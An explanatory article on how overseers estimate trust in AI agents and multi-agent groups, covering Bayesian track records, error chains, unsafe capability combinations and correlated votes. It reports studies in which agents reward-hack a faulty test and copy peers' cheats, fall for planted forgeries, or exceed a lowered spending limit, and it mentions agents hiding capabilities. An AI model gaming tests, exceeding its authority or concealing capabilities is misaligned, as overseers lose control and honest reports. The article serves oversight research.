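# How overseers should set and update trust in groups of AI agents

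## What is an overseer estimating when it trusts an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model, today usually a large language model, running in software that lets it plan, use tools and act over several steps. Companies use agents to write code, process insurance claims, answer customers and negotiate with suppliers, and some run many at once. Their overseers must decide how much the agents may do unsupervised, how closely to check their work, and what one agent's failure implies about the rest. These decisions depend on trust, which here means an estimate of how likely an agent is to behave acceptably in a given kind of task. Statisticians have good tools for estimating this for a single agent. It is harder to estimate for a group, because agents interact, make the same mistakes (correlated errors) and are often copies of one model.

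### Who runs the agents and who checks them

A model is a trained network, in practice a large file of numerical weights. A company can run the same model a thousand times, and each running instance is a copy. Copies share weights but may differ in their instructions, memory, tools and task. A fleet is many copies of one model working at the same time. A population is any set of agents whose actions someone must judge together, whether or not they share a model. The operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent and is responsible for it. The overseer is the person, organisation or system that decides how much freedom agents get and how closely to check them. One firm may be both operator and overseer, but a marketplace may have to oversee agents that hundreds of sellers operate.

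Trust in an agent depends as much on the software around the model as on the model itself. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop in which the model plans a step, the software turns the plan into an action, and the result comes back. Changing the tools or the instructions can change the agent's behaviour even though the model's weights stay the same.

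An overseer's trust in an agent determines the agent's permissions, its spending limit and the share of its actions that somebody checks. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical procurement agent with authority to spend $20,000. Partway through a several-day negotiation, the buyer notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit, and the buyer is left with the marketplace's dispute process. The same report suggests using automated rules for low-risk, reversible actions and having people review irreversible or unusual ones. Reviewers who get too many requests start to approve them by reflex.

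Checking everything also has drawbacks. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured trust as a drop in costly verification, meaning how much less an agent checked a teammate with a good record than a memoryless version of the same model did. Agents that kept verifying everything spent more, hesitated longer, and were more likely to fail through indecision than through misplaced trust. So maximum suspicion is a poor default, at least in that setting.

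### Calibrated trust, and the difference between reliability and intent

The idea that trust can be too high as well as too low comes from research on automation. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed why people rely on machines badly. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and the machine's capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust.

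In terms of probability, trust is calibrated if, for example, about 95% of the cases that an overseer gives 95% trust turn out well. But calibrated trust may not help an overseer choose which agents to check. If half of the agents succeed 99% of the time and the other half 81%, an overseer who gives every agent 90% trust is calibrated, yet those trust levels don't show which agents are less reliable. Lee and See therefore add resolution, which is how finely trust separates more capable systems from less capable ones, and specificity, which is whether trust follows particular functions and moments or only the system's long-run average.

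They also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior. An overseer may trust an agent highly and still check its work when a mistake would be ruinous.

An agent can fail because it lacks the skill or because it pursues something other than what its operator wants, so trust in it concerns both. Lee and See sort the evidence into performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes performance trust from moral trust, and points out that a system can be capable but deceptive, or reliable but unethical. It also notes that some philosophers call trust in AI "conceptual nonsense", because a machine has no good will to put trust in and people can only rely on it.

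An overseer can leave that dispute open and ask about behaviour, specifically whether the agent succeeds at its tasks (reliability) and whether it would misbehave if it could gain by it (intent). A clean record is direct evidence of reliability. It is evidence about intent only to the extent that it includes occasions when the agent could have gained by misbehaving, and many records include few of those.

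### The basic estimate

Suppose every task ends in success or failure and the agent has a fixed but unknown chance of success. Before seeing any results, the overseer treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Statisticians write this starting point, or prior, as Beta(1,1). After s successes and f failures, the updated distribution, or posterior, is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends this formula for small AI tests. The prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real record.

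An agent with 98 successes and 2 failures has a Beta(99,3) posterior. Its mean is 99/(99 + 3), or 97.1%, slightly below the raw 98% because of the imaginary failure. The variance of a general Beta(a,b) is ab/((a + b)²(a + b + 1)), which here gives a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points. The central 95% of the distribution runs from about 93.0% to 99.4%, so the record is consistent with failure rates from about one in 14 tasks to one in 160.

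More evidence at the same success rate narrows the spread. With 980 successes in 1,000 tasks, the standard deviation falls to about half a point. The estimate for an agent with no record has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 29 points. For an agent with 49 successes and 49 failures, the mean is also 50%, but the standard deviation is only 5 points. A single trust score of 0.5 does not distinguish an unknown agent from a mediocre one, so there is good reason to store the counts of successes and failures.

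The error bars in most AI test reports come from a different method, which uses the central limit theorem to treat the average's distribution as roughly bell-shaped. For 98 out of 100, it gives 98% plus or minus 2.7 points, which puts the upper limit above 100%. For 100 out of 100, it gives an error of zero, which is wrong. Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of small tests and found that, with 100 questions, this method's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The Beta posterior and the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions, both did better. For the 98-out-of-100 agent, the lower Wilson limit is also about 93.0%. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a trust score that uses the lower Wilson limit instead of the plain success rate wherever the stakes are high.

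Whether to use the mean or the lower limit depends on the decision. The mean is the right number for deciding whether a check is worth its cost. Suppose a check costs $5 and catches every failure, and a failure loses the whole value of the task. With an expected failure rate of 2.9%, leaving a $100 task unchecked loses $2.90 on average, which is less than the check costs. Leaving a $1,000 task unchecked loses $29 on average, so the check is worth it. The lower limit makes more sense when the overseer is about to grant a permission that it cannot easily take back.

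### What a perfect record proves

An agent that has never failed has an observed failure rate of zero, but an overseer shouldn't conclude that its true rate is zero. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n failure-free trials in a row is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n failure-free trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n (the rule of three). A hundred failure-free tasks give a bound of 3%, and three hundred give 1%. An overseer that can tolerate only one disaster in 100,000 tasks would need 300,000 failure-free tasks to reach that bound, so a track record alone will seldom be enough when the concern is rare catastrophes.

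Drug regulators use the rule when a trial finds no cases of a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that the rule can also suggest a higher frequency than the true one.

How much higher depends on what the overseer knew beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject to make scans clearer. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three puts the upper bound at 1.8%. A uniform prior gives nearly the same bound, 3/(n + 1), but it puts half its weight on reaction rates above 50%, which no radiologist would believe. The older substance caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients. With a prior centred on that rate, the same 167 patients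 give an upper bound of 0.11%, about a sixteenth as high.

An overseer who gets a new version of a familiar agent is in much the same position. Drawing on the predecessor's record is sensible if the two agents are alike, but as with the 167 patients, much of the final answer can come from assuming that they are.

Winkler and colleagues also warn that a deliberately cautious figure can backfire. A screening programme had tested about 13,000 newborns for rare metabolic disorders without a positive result when one co-author's daughter tested positive. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-alarm rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Using the posterior mean, which also drew on medical experts' knowledge of the test, gave 5.3%. The high estimate of false alarms made the positive result look less serious. Similarly, if an overseer's monitoring software has never raised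 a false alarm, assuming a deliberately high false-alarm rate makes the first real warning easier to dismiss.

### An agent that changes

The Beta model assumes that each party has a single success probability that never changes (ElSalamouny et al., 2009). But AI agents change as vendors update their models, operators rewrite their instructions, and their memory builds up.

The standard fix is to discount old evidence, an idea that goes back to the forgetting factor in *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002). At regular intervals, the overseer multiplies its counts of successes and failures by a number below one, then adds the new results. Suppose the agent with 98 successes and 2 failures gets a bad update and now fails half of its ten tasks each week. Without discounting, the estimate after two weeks is still 89%. If the overseer halves the old counts at the start of each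 week, the estimate is 89% after one week and 79% after two, which is still far above the true 50%.

The faster an overseer discounts old evidence, the less evidence it can accumulate. If the weight of past tasks halves every week, an agent that does 100 tasks a week never has more than 200 tasks' worth of evidence (100 + 50 + 25 and so on), so even a flawless record cannot push the upper bound on its failure rate below about 1.5%. Gradual discounting suits unannounced drift. When the overseer knows that the operator has swapped the model, it makes more sense to cut the old record at once than to let it fade.

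Idle time raises a similar problem. In the *Deterministic Conflict Resolution* design, trust decays towards 0.5 with a half-life of 30 days, so a score of 0.98 becomes 0.74 after a month and 0.62 after two. The plain Beta model also ignores when failures happen, so five in a row count as much as five scattered over a year. But for the agents in *Trust Between AI Agents*, clustered failures did more lasting damage to trust than the same number spread out, and trust recovered more slowly than it had first formed. That reaction is reasonable if a cluster means that something has changed, but if it was only bad luck, the agents kept making checks they did not need.

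### Four assumptions behind the number

These calculations are valid only if the next task resembles the ones in the record. This condition consists of four assumptions, and an overseer cannot test any of them with the statistics alone.

**It is the same agent.** A track record is evidence about a model together with its instructions, tools and memory, so changing any of these makes the record weaker evidence. Reid and colleagues recommend identifiers for individual running instances as well as for types of agent, because otherwise nobody can tell which instance produced the successes in the log. How much one copy's record counts as evidence about another is a separate problem, and a difficult one for fleets.

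**The past tasks are the same kind as the new one.** Under the *Deterministic Conflict Resolution* design, an agent with an excellent coding record still starts with a trust score of 0.5 the first time it acts on a medical question. Past tasks can also be too similar to each other. Bowyer and colleagues show that standard confidence intervals fail on small tests whose questions come in clusters, such as several about one passage of text. By the same logic, a hundred invoices from one supplier provide less evidence about an agent than a hundred from different suppliers.

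**Someone can check the outcome.** In software, a program can often test the result, so errors show up quickly. Legal work needs a qualified person to assess it, and a long-range plan may have no right answer to compare it with. Even a pass on an automatic test can be wrong or unearned. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes checking every recorded score again: whether the grader reproduces it, whether the agent earned it or skipped the work, whether the agent's claim of success matches what happened, and whether the score holds up on repetition. If this second check shows that five of the 98 successes were unearned, the expected failure rate rises from 2.9% to 7.8%.

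**The agent's good behaviour does not depend on the stakes being low.** This is the hardest of the four to defend because it concerns intent. If the agent's conduct depends on the amount, a thousand honest $10 payments reveal little about how it would handle a $1 million payment, and another thousand would only make the overseer more confident about how it handles small ones. Reid and colleagues note that one example proves an agent has a capability, but no finite set of tests proves that it lacks one it has reason to hide. An overseer can test the agent in situations where misbehaviour appears to benefit it, or look for evidence about how the agent works and how its developer trained it, which is closer to what Lee and See mean by process and purpose.

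### Where the assumptions weaken

How well these assumptions hold depends a good deal on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum rules that bind any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. It knows where its agents came from, and it can keep complete logs and give every copy its own identity, so good records are largely enough to establish whether it is dealing with the same agent. Checking outcomes is harder. Agents act faster than people can review them, and an organisation may verify each agent's part of a job while nobody compares the final result with what the user asked for. It is also harder to tell whether two tasks are of the same kind when the agents are general-purpose, because nobody can list in advance everything they might do. A company can also wrongly believe that it governs every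 agent. If a customer sends an AI agent to deal with the company's service agent, the system includes an agent that the company does not control.

Under federated governance, several organisations share rules, either by mutual agreement or on a platform's terms. Each can inspect its own agents but not the design, configuration or current state of the others', so a partner's agent may change while its record continues under the same name. Outcomes are harder to establish because each organisation's logs cover only its own systems. A field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" may also mean different things to the sender and the receiver, so two honestly kept logs of the same deal can disagree about whether it succeeded. The organisations' interests also differ, so a seller's agent may be reliable for the seller and still mislead the buyer. Shared identities, signed logs and joint testing partly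 solve these problems, if the members agree to pay for them.

Nobody governs an open environment as a whole, and all four assumptions are doubtful there. No one has the authority to issue identities to everyone, so an agent can cheat and return under another name. Conditions also change. A booking agent that passed its tests against a handful of rivals may face dozens six months later. Reputation scores, which pool many parties' reports, can substitute for direct experience, but the agents being scored can manipulate them. A hostile agent can also cooperate until it looks safe. Reid and colleagues therefore advise organisations to assume that any unknown agent may be adversarial, however cooperative it seems at first, and to limit how much their own agents can put at risk in dealing with it.

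## When do individually reliable agents make an unreliable group?

A track record covers one agent on one kind of task, but many jobs take a long series of steps, each building on the last. Suppose a job has fifty steps, any failure ruins it, and each step succeeds 99% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded. The whole job then succeeds about 60% of the time (0.99^50). With a hundred steps, it succeeds about 37% of the time. For the fifty-step job to succeed 95% of the time, each step's failure rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%.

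Such a chain can be unreliable even if its agents have no flaw in common. Shared mistakes make a vote among agents less informative, but they can make a chain more reliable. Suppose each of 50 steps fails on 1% of jobs. The chain succeeds on 99% of jobs if every step fails on the same ones, but on only 50% if no two steps fail on the same job.

Uncertainty about the agents also grows along the chain, so an overseer can know an agent's reliability to within a few percentage points and still know very little about the chain's. If the agent with 98 successes in 100 tasks performs all fifty steps, the 95% interval for its success rate, 93.0% to 99.4%, becomes roughly 3% to 74% for the whole job.

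### When checks repair a chain

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had agents solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs. They used 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each agent made a single move, and the system asked for that move repeatedly until one answer led every other by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one possible wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). At p = 0.99 and k = 3, the error rate per step drops from one in a hundred to about one in a million, and the chance of completing a fifty-step chain without an error rises from 60% to 99.995%. With k = 3 and a fairly small model, GPT-4.1-mini, the system made all the moves without an error.

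The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the agents had the winning strategy in their instructions and the system could count votes by exact matching. The method also works only if the right answer is the most likely one and repeated attempts don't keep failing on the same moves. In two test runs over 10,000 sample moves, no move went wrong both times. Even so, one move in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting. The system also had to discard overlong and badly formatted answers, whose errors tended to coincide.

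Voting among copies of the final agent cannot correct an error that all of them receive from the same upstream source, as *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out.

Such errors also become harder to detect as they pass from one agent to the next. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a line of four agents: a researcher that extracts figures from company filings, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer. They planted 346 wrong numbers after the first stage. In one example, Boeing's cost of goods sold becomes $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the wrong number to calculate an 8.3% increase, the writer describes the increase in terms of cost pressures, and the reviewer, who has no access to the filings, approves it. GPT-4o, auditing without the sources, flagged 72.0% of the planted errors in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in the final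 report.

With no checks, 60.7% of the errors survived to the end. An automatic check after every handoff reduced this to 16.2%, while the same check only at the end left 58.4%. The end check could only flag errors because no agent remained to fix them, which makes that figure weaker evidence for checking early. Better evidence is that the check after the first stage caught 75.4% of the errors, while the one after the third caught 10.7%. The checks compared the agents' numbers with reference values, which a company often won't have. In about a third of the cases they caught, the next agent dropped the wrong number without putting in the right one.

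### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

A group can also do harm when every member works as it should. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone.

In this framework, a capability is anything a system can do, and a rule lists capabilities that together yield another. The closure of a set of capabilities is the set itself plus every capability that can be reached from it by applying the rules repeatedly. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

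The smallest example has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and the forbidden f, and one rule, which is that u₁ and u₂ together yield f. For instance, u₁ could be reading patients' medical records, u₂ posting to a public website, and f publishing the records. The first agent has only u₁, so the rule does not apply, its closure is {u₁}, and it is safe. The second has only u₂ and is safe for the same reason. When the two agents pool their capabilities, the rule applies, so their closure is {u₁, u₂, f} and the pair is unsafe.

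Two safe agents can make an unsafe pair only because the rule contains an "and". If every rule needed only one input, the pair could reach only what at least one of the agents could already reach alone. A map of which single capability leads to which other one therefore can't show this problem.

The proof takes a few lines, and Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied combined privileges for decades. In practice, the result means that an overseer should check the pooled capabilities of the whole group. The group is unsafe exactly when the pool contains a minimal unsafe set, which is an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one capability is removed. Spera classes recognizing such a set as computationally hard, but the paper's own procedure does it quickly by computing the closure of the set, then the closure without each capability in turn. The hard part in practice is writing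 down the rules for general-purpose agents.

The theorem does not show how often safe agents combine unsafely. It concerns what agents could do, and it assumes that they pool all their capabilities, which may not hold for agents that cannot pass anything to each other. The model also cannot represent a reviewer that blocks an action, because in it an extra capability can never make a set safer. Spera found steps that need several inputs at once in 42.6% of 900 recorded runs of tool-using agents. This figure is not an estimate of harm, because such a step can be harmless, such as issuing an itinerary that requires both a flight and a hotel booking.

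How often individually safe agents become unsafe as a group is still unknown. The closest evidence comes from combining changes to a single agent. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of updates to an agent's memory, instructions, skills and tools, where each update was safe and useful alone. Combining them caused a safety violation in 22 of 157 pairs on one benchmark, 2 of 11 on a second and 19 of 1,243 on a third. These rates range from 1.5% to 18%, and much of that spread probably reflects how the researchers constructed the pairs. In 15 of 138 triples on one benchmark and 3 of 578 on another, a violation occurred only when all three updates were combined. All the tests used one model, Qwen3-32B.

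### A weak reader between a strong agent and the evidence

In many systems, an orchestrator agent divides up the work and hands parts of it to sub-agents, which often run on cheaper models. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested what happens when the cheaper model does the reading. They used two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and a simple system of their own. The agents answered questions about 180 invented facts using a store of files that contained planted forgeries. The genuine record stayed in place, and most forgeries carried two clues, a date earlier than that of the record they supposedly corrected and a missing catalogue line. Wang and Mannby counted a failure when an agent answered a question correctly without the forgery but incorrectly with it.

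In Claude Code, the orchestrator was Claude Opus 5 and the sub-agent was Claude Haiku 4.5. In Codex, the orchestrator was GPT-5.6-sol and the sub-agent was GPT-5.6-terra. The table shows the number of failures out of 180, and a dash means there was no such test.

| Product and forgery | Strong model alone | Weak model alone | Strong model with weak sub-agent | Strong model with equal sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
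| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, five forged documents | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Codex, correction notice | 172 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex, repeated false report | 0 | – | 0 | – |

The main finding, shown in the first three rows, is that a strong model almost never fell for the forgery when it read the files itself, but often did when a weaker model read them for it. Delegation alone does not explain this, since delegating to an equally strong sub-agent did almost no damage, and delegation caused no errors in stores without forgeries.

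The other rows show that the finding has limits. Wang and Mannby report only two failures in 1,080 trials in which a strong model read the files itself, but that count excludes forgeries such as the correction notice, which fooled Codex's strong model almost every time. They limit the effect to "a forgery a careful reader catches, read by one who does not".

Claude Code's records show part of what went wrong. When Opus 5 read the five forged documents itself, it pointed out the missing catalogue details in all 180 runs. The sub-agent's summaries mentioned them in only 96 runs, and the orchestrator still accepted the false answer in 21 of those.

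In a simulation, an attacker fooled a worker agent, which then reported to an aggregator, an agent that combines others' results. Five different aggregators repeated the worker's error in 751 of 757 trials. When they also received the original source, they made no errors in 780 trials. An aggregator with a single report and nothing to compare it with can do little except repeat it, so the 751 errors reflect the aggregators' limited information more than a tendency to believe false reports.

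### Agents that serve different people

The agents in those tests all worked on one question for one user. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents whose users compete for something. Its 77 scenarios involve an overnight budget of AI computation, a full clinic calendar, a shared food order or booking, and a queue for merging code changes before a deadline. Each scenario was run with one coordinator serving all the users and with a team in which each user had their own agent. Agents could message each other in only some of the teams. Current models could handle the individual requests, so that differences in results would reflect coordination.

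On the computing budget, Claude Opus 5 teams with messages achieved 30% of the best possible result, against 64% for the coordinator. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. Without messages, Opus 5 teams achieved 7% and Sonnet 5 teams 2%. The gap between teams and coordinator was smaller in the code queue, where Opus 5 teams reached 81% and the coordinator 92%.

Larger teams suffered from inaction. As the computing teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5. In the food and booking scenarios, the problem was often timing. One user had a special request, and in 94–99% of completed team runs someone sent it to the agent that placed the order. But the message entered that agent's working text before the agent committed to the order in only 47–67% of those runs.

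Teams that could communicate more sometimes did worse. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams without direct messages booked urgent patients and rebooked displaced ones 81.0% of the time, against 69.5% for teams with direct messages. Agents without direct messages could still read shared patient notes, which may have been enough to coordinate.

Some of these failures were easy to fix. Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents to insist on a same-day visit for urgent patients, to act on information from relatives' calls, and to book before ending a call. Success for Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The coordinator ran without those instructions, so the comparison favours the team, but the result shows that separate agents can do this job well. That matters because people who do not trust each other may be unwilling to share a coordinator.

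### A forbidden shortcut that spreads

Agents can also change one another's behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents in total, with the hypotheses and analysis for each experiment fixed in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one visible test was faulty, so that every correct solution failed it. Their instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6-luna, and 7% of the agents running on that model cheated when working alone. Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw a cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work.

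These two percentages seem to come from teams whose records filled up with live work, so some of the gap may reflect problems that invite cheating. A separate experiment provided a cleaner test by planting the cheats. GPT-5.6-luna agents cheated 44% of the time with no accepted cheat in the record and 96% with one. For GPT-4.1, the two rates were 9% and 86%, and for GPT-5.6-terra they were 17% and 58%. The high 44% rate probably comes from a sentence saying that code is accepted when it passes the visible tests. 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when they had that sentence and no teammates' work to copy.

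Catching cheats did not stop other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. Vaid suggests that agents treat an "accepted" label as permission, and that the code itself also shows them how to pass a test that honest work cannot pass.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far one cheat could spread. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Of the remaining agents, 11% cheated in the first round after the cheat appeared and 30% cheated three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

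The effect has limits. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. That may not be a stable difference between developers, since Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Every agent in the networks ran the same model, so a shared susceptibility probably helped the cheating spread.

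Still, an overseer who had tested these agents one at a time would have expected about 7% of them to cheat. An agent's track record reflects the conditions it was tested under, including whose work it could read.

### Is a group only as safe as its weakest member?

Wang and Mannby conclude that a system is only as safe as its weakest link. If a job needs every member to succeed, as in a chain, the group mathematically cannot succeed more often than its least reliable member. But this is only an upper limit. In the fifty-step chain, the weakest member is 99% reliable but the group is only 60% reliable. In Spera's example, two perfectly safe members form an unsafe pair. An overseer who rated these groups by their weakest member would trust them too much.

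Other groups do better than their weakest member. The voting system for the Towers of Hanoi made no errors, even though its model sometimes gets single moves wrong. In Wang and Mannby's results, Haiku 4.5 alone accepted the five forged documents in 136 of 180 cases, while the system that relied on it accepted them in 75. Claude Code and Haiku 4.5 also failed on mostly different facts. With the archivist's note, Claude Code failed on 20 facts, only 5 of which were among the 22 that Haiku 4.5 got wrong alone.

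Small design changes also removed most of the harm. In a test where the system failed 15 times out of 40, adding a verifier that made the sub-agent quote the original record cut the failures to 3. A verifier told only that the store might be unreliable cut them to 1. The attack did not work in a code repository, where an agent can check a claim with a single search. The weakest-member rule is therefore best read as a finding about systems in which the other agents can get the evidence only through a weak agent.

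Replacing weak members with stronger ones may not be enough to make a group reliable. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of large models reached near-total consensus and corrected almost no errors, while small models stayed more independent. By contrast, Wang and Mannby's equally strong sub-agents caused almost no failures. Both results may hold if strong models judge original documents well but defer too readily to one another's well-argued conclusions.

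The evidence on lead agents is mixed too. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) tested teams that included faulty agents, using the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Accuracy fell by about 5.5 points in teams with a lead agent, 10.5 in teams of equals and 23.7 in teams arranged in a line. The paper attributes the smaller drop in teams with a lead to the lead's access to several answers to the same question.

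*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. Relative to a single agent, errors multiplied 17.2 times in teams whose members worked without contact, 7.8 times in teams of peers and 4.4 times in teams with a central coordinator. Yet average success was similar for single agents (46.6%), teams of peers (47.7%) and coordinated teams (46.3%). After adjusting for other differences, the study found no significant effect of error multiplication on success. The task made far more difference. Compared with a single agent, coordinated teams did 80.8% better on financial analysis and 50.3% worse on a planning game.

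A lead agent can also become a bottleneck. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested, in more than 29,000 runs, what happens when messages between agents are lost, delayed or corrupted. Under these faults, flat teams completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.2% for hierarchical teams and 3.3% for agents working in sequence. Most of the flat teams' advantage came from having a second path for evidence to reach the agent that needed it. This fits the older result that a lead can catch a bad answer when it sees several. If the lead depends on a single message, it fails when that message is lost, delayed or corrupted.

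In *Worse Together*, having a lead helped when somebody had to set priorities. On the computing budget, teams with a lead did better than the leaderless team in every version Paliskara and colleagues tried with the Claude models. In the food and booking scenarios, allowing only a lead to place the order made little difference. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 episodes, 47.4% succeeded with a lead and 45.5% succeeded with no change. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73.1%.

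Warnings from honest peers can work without any lead. In Vaid's networks, cheating reached 12% when the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test and 30% when they didn't. In another experiment, one unlabelled cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But warnings did much less once the system had approved the cheat. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label and 82% if it was labelled "accepted". A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid therefore recommends labelling work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, and getting warnings to the team before it is labelled.

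## How many independent judgements does a group of agents contain?

Suppose an overseer asks two agents whether a payment is fraudulent. Half of such payments are fraudulent, both agents are calibrated, and both report an 80% chance of fraud. The chance of fraud is about 94% if the agents relied on independent evidence, but 80% if they relied on the same evidence.

If half of all payments of a certain kind are fraudulent, and two agents each report an 80% chance that one such payment is fraudulent, the combined probability is easiest to calculate in odds. The starting chance of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 80% is odds of 4 to 1, so each agent's evidence multiplied the odds by four. Two independent pieces of evidence multiply them by sixteen, and odds of 16 to 1 are a probability of 94.1%. If both agents saw the same evidence, the second report adds nothing, and the probability stays at 80%.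 If the starting chance were 90% instead, a report of 80% would mean that the agent had found evidence that the payment was honest, and two independent reports of 80% would together mean 64%.

Testing each agent's calibration separately cannot show which case applies, because in both cases each agent's 80% reports come true 80% of the time. The overseer needs a record of both agents' reports on the same payments. With enough such payments, it can count how often the payment was fraudulent when both agents said 80%.

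### What averaging does to calibrated forecasts

A common way to combine forecasts is to average them. In the example this gives 80%, which is too low if the evidence was independent. Ranjan and Gneiting proved more generally in *Combining Probability Forecasts* (2010) that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated unless the forecasts are always identical.

The average p of two calibrated forecasts, p₁ and p₂, is itself calibrated only if the two never differ. To see why, let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let E stand for the long-run average. Because p₁ is calibrated, E[y·p₁] = E[p₁²], and the same holds for p₂. If p were calibrated too, E[y·p] would equal E[p²]. But E[y·p] exceeds E[p²] by ¼·E[(p₁ − p₂)²], which is positive if the forecasts ever differ. On the whole, high averages are then too low and low ones too high. Ranjan and Gneiting correct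 this by stretching the average away from the middle, using a curve fitted to past outcomes.

Wang (2026), in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, argues that if calibrated agents have positively correlated beliefs and each minimises its own forecasting error, they will report probabilities that are systematically too low for events with a chance below 50%. In a simulation of five agents, the share of missed events rose from 2.8% to 20.3%.

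The theorem behind this claim is weak. It assumes that the true probability, given everyone's beliefs, is the average of those beliefs. By the proof above, if each belief is calibrated, the average can be right only when all the agents always believe the same thing, and then there is no distortion. The theorem also doesn't establish the direction of the bias. In Wang's derivation, an agent moves its report halfway from its own belief to the belief it expects the other agent to hold. If both agents have the same average belief, these adjustments cancel out over many cases, because high beliefs are adjusted down and low ones up.

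The effect also hardly appears in Wang's tests on real data. On two network-intrusion datasets and one card-fraud dataset, the aggregation rule that Wang recommends missed 0.9%, 4.1% and 16.2% of events, while an ordinary majority vote missed 1.1%, 4.6% and 15.4%. The models' forecasts in these tests had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but correlated forecasts are a problem only if the errors are correlated, since two perfect forecasters would also always agree.

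### Condorcet's theorem and the effective number of votes

Many systems collect votes instead of probabilities. The classic argument for doing so is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It assumes a question with two possible answers and an odd number of voters, each of whom is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If p is below one half, its accuracy falls towards zero. The majority of nine voters is right 87% of the time if each voter is right 67.5% of the time, but only 27% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

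Correlated errors reduce the benefit. Score each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let r be the average correlation between two agents' scores. The effective number of votes in a group of k agents is then

k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The formula comes from survey statistics. When k errors are independent, the variance of their average is 1/k times that of a single error. When each pair of errors has correlation r, the factor is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The effective number is the size of the independent group whose average would have the same variance. It equals k when r is 0 and falls to 1 when r is 1. For r between 0 and 1, it stays below 1/r however large the group is. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand agents provide about 9.9 effective votes and a million provide just under 10.

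### Nine judges worth two votes

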